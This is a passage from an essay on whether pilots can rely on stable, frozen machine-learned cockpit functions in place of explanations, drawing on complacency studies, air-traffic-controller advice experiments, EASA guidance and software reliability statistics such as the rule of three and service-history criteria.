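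After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures, which the researchers called complacency. When people had nothing to do except monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Pilots nearly always have several things to do, so their situation is more like that of the first group, who had other tasks besides monitoring.

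Constant reliability differs from constant behaviour, which limits how far this result counts against keeping software steady so that pilots can learn it. In the experiment, the automation failed at a steady rate. A frozen function can fail at very different rates on different routes, because its accuracy depends on the conditions it meets, and a function whose weights changed every night could still be right 95% of the time every day. The experiment gives no reason to think that retraining a model would keep pilots alert, and an airline can't reasonably hold their attention by making its equipment less reliable every ten minutes.

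It does suggest that the better a frozen function gets, the less a busy pilot will check it. If a retrained version then introduces a new error, the pilots using it will have learned from experience to look elsewhere.

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki disputed the word "complacency", arguing that missing a failure doesn't prove that somebody was monitoring badly. If an operator with other work to do should check a gauge every 30 seconds, and a malfunction is visible for 10 seconds, the operator will miss two-thirds of the malfunctions even when checking on schedule. To show complacency, researchers would have to establish how often people should look and then find that they look less often. Even if the operator isn't to blame, the failures still go unnoticed.

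Much of the early evidence also came from one laboratory, at the Catholic University of America. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes another study there of reliability and missed failures. Indramani Singh, who co-authored the 1993 experiment, later worked on a larger one at Banaras Hindu University. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training on the automation and varied its reliability. However, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. If that is right, airline pilots' experience would not protect them.

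### Advice in the controller's own style

Another way to make a system easy to anticipate is to have it do what its user would have done. The European research project MAHALO tried this with air traffic controllers, who have to tell pilots to turn, climb or descend when their aircraft are on course to pass too close together.

In Westin, Borst and colleagues' *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they worked with an automated agent that suggested a new heading for one of the two aircraft. Some suggestions matched the individual controller's own habits, some matched the group's, and some came from a model optimized to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. The study also varied how much the display showed about each suggestion.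 The lowest level showed only the new heading, the next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added a written explanation, including the intended distance between the aircraft.

The analysis covered 32 controllers, and the results differed between Italy and Sweden. In one of the two Italian scenarios, controllers agreed most with the optimized suggestions. They altered the intended separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal suggestions, which were supposed to match their own habits. In Sweden, personal suggestions did well in both scenarios. Optimized ones did about as well in the first but were clearly the least popular in the second.

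The optimized models also differed. The Italian one aimed for separations of about 7 nautical miles and gave its advice early, while the Swedish one aimed for about 10.5 and gave it later. Westin and colleagues therefore looked at each controller's preferred separation, and found that controllers whose preference was closer to the model's target tended to respond better to its advice. This explanation is plausible, but it came from comparing groups of only seven or nine people. Seven measures, three levels of display and four scenarios allowed up to 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. The paper lists eleven significant ones, and not all of them favour the explanation.

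Showing more information on the display had no significant overall effect. If anything, controllers responded less favourably to suggestions that came with more detail. Westin and colleagues sensibly suggest that controllers who can see the intended separation can also see when they would have chosen a different one. An explanation that helps a controller reject unsuitable advice is useful, even though it lowers the acceptance rate.

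MAHALO did not ask controllers to predict a suggestion before they saw it. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance among the effects the project set out to study. But controllers have an obvious way to predict personalised advice, which is to ask themselves what they would do.

That works only if the controller would do the same thing each time, and most of them did not. When the same conflict came up again in the first session, they often chose a different aircraft, turned it the other way or left a different distance between the aircraft. A deterministic copy of a person's habits may be more consistent than the person. The researchers also had too little data to train reliable personal models, so they built them by looking for patterns in each controller's solutions. A personal model retrained on a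 few dozen new cases could change a lot from one version to the next.

### Explanations and the next output

Some experiments do ask people to predict a model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran several in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some participants could see how it calculated the price, and others saw only the result. Before seeing the model's price for a new apartment, each participant guessed what it would be.

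People guessed the model's output best when it used two features and they could see the calculation, which is good evidence that an explanation can improve prediction when the system is simple enough. But those people were no more likely to follow the model where that would have helped them. People who could see the calculation were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, and the researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. Similarly, a pilot given the formula for the headwind function might become very good at anticipating its advice but less likely to question the wind reading.

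Engineers can't present a larger model's whole calculation in a usable form, so they produce partial explanations, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most for one answer. In 2020, Hase and Mohit Bansal (who was not involved in the Marvin experiments) tested five methods of producing such explanations. Participants studied a model's answers with or without explanations, then predicted its answers to new cases or to altered versions of cases they had seen. The explanations clearly helped in very few conditions. One method helped with data in tables, and another helped people predict the effect of an alteration. Participants' opinions of an explanation did not indicate whether it had helped them.

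*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reaches a compatible conclusion from a large online study, in which people who won more often also estimated the AI's abilities better. It proposes that people need to analyse a system's behaviour as well as understand the technology. People may have won because they understood the AI, or they may have come to understand it by playing well.

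Together with the grid experiment, these results favour showing people what a system does in well-chosen cases over describing how it works, at least for systems too large to explain completely. The comparison is indirect, because no single experiment used both approaches on the same task and had people predict what the system would do.

### From short sessions to years of flying

Unlike these participants, airline pilots know the subject, train for the equipment, and may use it for years. These advantages should help them learn its behaviour far better than somebody using Marvin for the first time.

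However, pilots may get few chances to learn a system's errors, even over years of use. The player who lost money on small circles met several errors in the first 45 rounds. A pilot who sees ten of a cockpit function's decisions on each of 500 flights a year sees 5,000 decisions a year. If the function is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the pilot will meet one error every two years on average, and may not recognize it. If the manufacturer also retrains the function every year, most pilots will never see a given version make a mistake.

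Every flight gives pilots examples of a function's ordinary outputs, unlike its errors. A pilot could learn within weeks that advice to descend usually appears at around 40 knots, and could notice just as quickly that it now appears at 42. Pilots should therefore learn fairly well from experience what a function normally does, but not where it fails, and the Marvin experiments measured knowledge of where a system fails.

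Studies of drivers have begun to distinguish how much experience drivers have from what that experience includes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) notes that researchers know more about gaps in drivers' understanding than about how it develops over time. The foundation's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023) describes a simulator study that exposed drivers to different numbers and types of edge cases, situations beyond what the system can handle. Simulators could do the same for pilots, exposing them in an afternoon to failures that would take decades to encounter in regular airline flying. But instructors can only include failures they know about and can reproduce, which was already difficult with TCAS's "Adjust vertical speed" advisory.

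That advisory is also a reason to take the laboratory results seriously. The airline pilots who pulled or pushed according to the green area relied on a rule that worked only for the simplest advisories, much like the player who thought only red circles mattered. The size of an effect measured on Mechanical Turk is a poor guide to how often this will happen in a cockpit, but people seem to form such rules in a similar way in both settings.

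Researchers could test airline pilots directly without much new equipment, because airlines typically bring them into a simulator every six months. An instructor could stop the exercise just before the machine-learned function gives its advice and ask the pilot to write down what the advice will be. Six months later, after an update that half of the pilots had read about, the instructor could ask again.

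## Can stable behaviour replace explanation?

If pilots could predict a function's advice, they would have little obvious reason to ask how it worked. A frozen, deterministic function has done the same thing in the same conditions since it was installed. Its pilots have learned what it does and can rely on it without knowing why. They already treat most of their equipment this way, and few could describe the equations in an autopilot. An explanation may also be wrong, whereas a pilot who has watched a function on 300 flights knows what it did on those flights.

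The substitution claim is that stable behaviour can replace an explanation. It has serious defenders, although some of them defend a slightly different claim.

### Relying on a system without knowing why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and London thinks similar evidence can justify using an opaque diagnostic algorithm. He would limit each algorithm to the tasks it has been tested on.

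In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued that people can justifiably trust a black-box medical algorithm if it is reliable. They count testing, expert knowledge and the algorithm's record of successes and failures among the grounds for judging it reliable. They add that a doctor who trusts a result may still have ethical reasons not to act on it.

These are arguments about reliability, and a program can be stable without being reliable. Doctors and the people in most of the experiments read the result before deciding what to do, whereas a pilot may need to be ready for a turn before it begins.

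Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, gave the aviation version of this argument when he said that pilots don't care whether a function uses a neural network. Evans reports that Ford also said engineers verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the technology. This is narrower than the claim that stable behaviour can replace explanation, since a pilot who doesn't care how engineers built a function may still want to know what it took into account. Neither Ford nor Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, who spoke on the same panel, relied on stability alone. Ford expected failure alerts, and Durand described layers of hardware and software that detect a fault, warn the pilot and switch to a safe mode.

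### What EASA and the pilots' association want

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, rejects black boxes in safety-critical aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. It adds that labelling a system "AI" does not justify understanding it less.

Defenders of the substitution claim can reply that pilots don't follow the processing inside an autopilot either. But the association also wants outputs to be open to scrutiny after a failure, which is mainly a job for engineers and investigators. Freezing the software helps them because they can replay the recorded inputs through the same version and change one at a time to see which mattered. In its concept paper, EASA asks for recordings that would make this possible.

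For pilots, EASA wants operational explanations, meaning understandable information on how a system reached its results. It expects people to become less aware of the logic behind decisions as AI takes over more of them. The requirement depends on what the system does. An improved traffic display would be Level 1A in EASA's classification and needs no explanation beyond what existing cockpit rules require. A system that recommends a diversion airport would be Level 1B, and its explanations should help the pilot judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. They might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed and the source of its data. A function that recommends a cruising level seems closer to Level 1B.

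EASA accepts part of the argument that stable behaviour can replace explanation. It counts what pilots learn in training as "latent explainability", because they can use that knowledge to work out why the system did something. It also accepts that people who trust a system may need less detailed explanations, and that in an emergency the explanation can come afterwards. It lists predictable decisions and repeated good outcomes among the things that build trust.

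EASA does not treat fixed behaviour as a replacement for explanation. According to Halldale, EASA says its proposed framework prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems and makes explainability a key element. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA expects additional safety measures where engineers can't fully understand a model's internal logic.

EASA's case has a weakness too, because much of it concerns trust. An explanation can make pilots trust a function more without helping them anticipate it. In the experiments described earlier, explanations of complex models often failed to improve people's predictions.

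### Three hundred uneventful flights

Suppose a pilot has made 300 flights with one version of a function and has never been surprised by it. If surprises occur independently on a fraction p of flights, the chance of seeing none in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a surprise rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the pilot can exclude, at 95% confidence, only surprise rates above about 1%. A shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without an event.

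Many important behaviours are much rarer. If a function does something unexpected once in 10,000 sectors, a pilot has about a 3% chance of seeing it in 300 sectors (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance, the pilot would need to fly about 30,000 sectors, which would take 60 years at 500 sectors a year.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied the same formula to software failures. As with the runway-detection network, chance enters only through the inputs the software happens to receive. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a 10-hour flight. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

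Cruise advice can be held to a much lower standard. A surprise on 1% of flights might be acceptable if it wastes only a little fuel, but much less so if it is a turn in the wrong direction. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later objected, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, to readers who had attributed a fixed numerical limit to their earlier work. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim and on how confident someone needs to be in it.

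In that earlier work, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who begins with no opinion about how often a program fails and then watches it run without failure for a period t₀. The chance that it will run without failure for a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). If a surprise counts as a failure, the pilot's 300 sectors without one give a 91% chance of no surprise in the next 30 sectors, 50% for the next 300 and 9% for the next 3,000.

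Pilots start with some confidence in the equipment because they know that somebody has tested and approved it. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, this prior confidence counts as a number of uneventful sectors already flown. If it is worth 10,000 sectors, the chance of no surprise in the next 300 is 10,000/10,300, or 97.1%, on the first day. After 300 uneventful sectors it is 10,300/10,600, or 97.2%, so the pilot's own experience has added almost nothing. The pilot's confidence may be well founded, but it rests on the engineers' evidence, which probably concerns failures rather than surprises.

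All these figures also hold only if the 300 sectors are a fair sample of future flying. A pilot who spent them flying between the same two cities in summer has learned little about how the system behaves on long winter routes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can vary considerably between environments, and knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

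Freezing a model keeps each of the pilot's observations valid for as long as that version is installed, but the pilot learns nothing about other cases by seeing the same one repeatedly.

### What the fleet finds out

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly four sectors a day completes 30,000 sectors in 75 days, which gives it about a 95% chance of encountering the one-in-10,000 behaviour. In a year, it would encounter the behaviour about 15 times. With two pilots on each flight and 500 sectors per pilot a year, the airline would need about 584 pilots. Fewer than 30 of them would see the behaviour that year, and the rest would know about it only if somebody told them.

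The information would reach the manufacturer only if the pilots who saw the behaviour recognized it as unusual and reported it, and the airline passed the report on. The usual reporting systems deal with failures, so a function that works as designed but surprises its pilot may produce no report. EASA wants recorded data to be good enough to reveal deviations from expected behaviour, but an automatic check would look for deviations from the designer's expectations, and the data would not include the pilot's.

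Engineers can also gather evidence faster than any fleet. If one test takes a tenth of a second, they can run 864,000 in a day. A pilot who sees 5,000 of the function's decisions a year would see 150,000 in a 30-year career. Butler and Finelli found that such accelerated testing can reach even the one-in-a-billion standard if a system receives inputs rarely. At a tenth of a second per test, the testing would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, but 1.14 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do.

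By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but they still had doubts about other things, such as the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is correct. To detect surprises, an oracle would need a statement of what pilots expect, which a manufacturer could write. For the headwind function, the manufacturer could state in the manual that advice to descend always appears at a displayed headwind of 41 knots or more, and never at 39 or less. Engineers could check that statement on millions of inputs and count the exceptions. Pilots would then have a rule with a known error rate, without having been given an explanation of the network.

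### When an update restarts the count

A new version can invalidate all this experience. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about conventional software, where a bad repair can make a program much less reliable. They thought the only way to be confident that a repair had introduced no new fault was to run the program for a long time without seeing one. They also cited evidence that large systems can reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

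The table shows what a pilot flying 500 sectors a year could conclude from an uneventful run on each version, if nothing carried over from the previous version.

| Time between updates | Sectors on each version | Surprise rates excluded at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 500 | Above 0.6% |
| Six months | 250 | Above 1.2% |
| One month | 42 | Above 7% |
| One week | 10 | Above 26% |

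A pilot's experience with the old version still counts for the new one if engineers can show that the two behave alike. Suppose they run both on 30,000 representative recorded sectors and find no difference in the outputs. By the rule of three, they can exclude disagreement on more than 0.01% of sectors. A pilot who had excluded surprise rates above 1% for the old version can then exclude rates above 1.01% for the new one, though with slightly less confidence because either bound could be wrong. The comparison needs no oracle, because the engineers only have to check whether the outputs match, not whether they are correct.

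The pilot's experience carries over from one version to another only where the two behave the same. The retrained headwind function behaves as the old one did except between 40 and 42 knots. A churn figure would not identify that band, so the manufacturer has to say where the changes are.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same problem with alarms. They observed that when a new model replaces an alarm system, the risk is relatively easy to assess only if the new model mimics the old one almost perfectly. Otherwise, the effect on safety also depends on how its false and missed alarms have changed, on its display and on the operators' training.

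### Service history as certification evidence

DO-178C allows a manufacturer to seek certification credit for a product's service history, offering it as an alternative way to meet some of the standard's objectives. The previous edition, DO-178B, defined service history as a continuous period of operation in a known environment with a record of successive failures. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) lists six things that the acceptability of a service history depends on. The same list can be used to judge a pilot's experience.

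| What DO-178B considered | A pilot's 300 sectors |
| --- | --- |
| Configuration management | The pilot may not know which version each aircraft had |
| Effectiveness of problem reporting | The pilot relies on memory and may miss errors |
| Stability and maturity | Good while the version stays the same |
| Relevance of the environment | Limited to the pilot's routes and seasons |
| Actual error rates | Too few sectors to detect rare errors |
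| Impact of modifications | Unknown unless the manufacturer explains them |

Freezing the weights helps directly with stability, and makes configuration management possible. It does little for the other four.

Manufacturers have found the conditions hard to meet even with proper records. Ferrell and Ferrell say that service history seems simple but has proved extremely problematic in practice. An industry committee tried to set minimum periods of service based on how critical the software was, but could not agree. The proposals came from the study of software reliability, a field some considered immature.

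In *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, a later report for the FAA, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) found that DO-178C still gives no numerical criteria for service history. The manufacturer and the authority agree on them case by case. Mutuel and colleagues drew up a series of questions for deciding whether a history is usable, and most routes through it end in discarding the history. At best, a history might support some claims for level D equipment.

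They also proposed a simpler approach based on minimum periods: more than a million equivalent flight hours for level A, 10,000 for level B, 100 for level C and one for level D. The report does not make these figures FAA policy. At two hours per sector, 300 sectors would total 600 hours, more than the proposed minimum for level C but far less than that for level B. Even a million hours without failure would rule out only failure rates above about three per million hours, so for level A software the record could only supplement other evidence.

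Mutuel and colleagues suggest that when an update or new installation changes the configuration but keeps some operating modes, a manufacturer may be able to claim the old configuration's history for those modes only. Pilots could treat their own experience in the same way if they knew which behaviour the versions shared.

Aviation was cautious about putting numbers on software reliability long before machine learning. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini quoted avionics guidance that set no failure probability for software because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. They criticized authorities for demanding extreme reliability and then accepting evidence that could not demonstrate it. Other industries make more use of statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for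 validating the most critical systems, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What pilots use explanations for

Pilots can use an explanation to predict what a function will do in familiar conditions, to predict what it will do in new ones, or to recognize that something has gone wrong. The claim that stable behaviour can replace explanation is much stronger for the first use than for the other two.

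A pilot who knows that advice to descend appears at a displayed 41 knots gains almost nothing from learning that the model's weight is 0.5 and its bias is −20. Stable behaviour can replace explanation here if the pilot can see the relevant conditions and has met them often enough. Some functions never become familiar, however consistently they behave. MCAS, for example, was meant to stay inactive in normal flight, so pilots could not have learned about it by watching it work.

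Pilots will find it harder to predict a frozen model's behaviour in new conditions. Engineers who design a bridge for heavier loads than it will carry can be fairly confident that it will cope with lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally doesn't allow this kind of reasoning, because a small change in its input can cause a large change in its output. A realistic cruise function might have given sensible advice in every headwind up to 80 knots. Its response to a 110-knot headwind is already fixed, but the pilot has no experience from which to predict it.

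A short explanation can help with this. Suppose the manual says that the function compares the fuel needed at each level and ignores turbulence. A pilot using the function in turbulence for the first time can predict that it will keep recommending the rough level if that saves fuel. The manual's sentence does not describe individual weights, and it would stay true after retraining if the manufacturer kept the same inputs. Engineers may struggle to find a sentence this simple that is also true of a large network, but EASA expects them to ensure that each explanation is valid.

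Published operating limits can sometimes replace the explanation. If the manufacturer has tested the function only up to 80 knots, it can say so and make the function withhold advice above that speed. The pilot then knows that the function will give no advice at 110 knots, without knowing anything about the network. EASA uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a model is designed to handle. It wants systems to monitor whether they are still within that domain, and pilots to be trained in what to do when they are not. This also addresses the cockpit association's concern that a system at its limits might stop answering, or invent an answer, without telling the user.

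Limits work only for conditions that somebody thought to include. A headwind of 70 knots, a very light aircraft and exceptionally cold air might each be within the limits, but the combination may be new to the model. If there is time, the system can reduce the danger by announcing its next action, so that pilots don't have to predict it. EASA gives the example of a system that can lower the landing gear, which should tell the crew before it acts so that they can prepare.

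Stable behaviour helps somewhat in recognizing faults because it gives the pilot a baseline. If the headwind function suddenly advises descent at a displayed 26 knots, the pilot has good reason to suspect a problem. If the function is frozen, the pilot can also rule out that it learned something new on the previous flight. But an explanation could narrow the problem down much faster. If the function showed that it had used a headwind of 62 knots, the pilot would see at once that it was not using the wind on the display.

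But a pilot relying on a baseline cannot tell a fault from a rare, correct response that they have never seen. A baseline also fails if the fault was there from the start, because the faulty behaviour will look normal. The alerts that Ford and Durand described would help if a monitor could detect the fault, but an incorrect wind value of 45 knots is plausible enough that it might pass every check. Showing the pilot the main inputs would give a modest explanation and would probably be cheap to implement.

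When an update changes the system's behaviour, a change notice can replace an explanation. Suppose the new headwind function gives no advice at a displayed 41 knots. A pilot who remembers the old version may suspect the wind sensor. A notice that the threshold for advice has moved from 40 to 42 knots would prevent this mistake without explaining why retraining moved it, but a notice of "improved fuel efficiency" alone would not.
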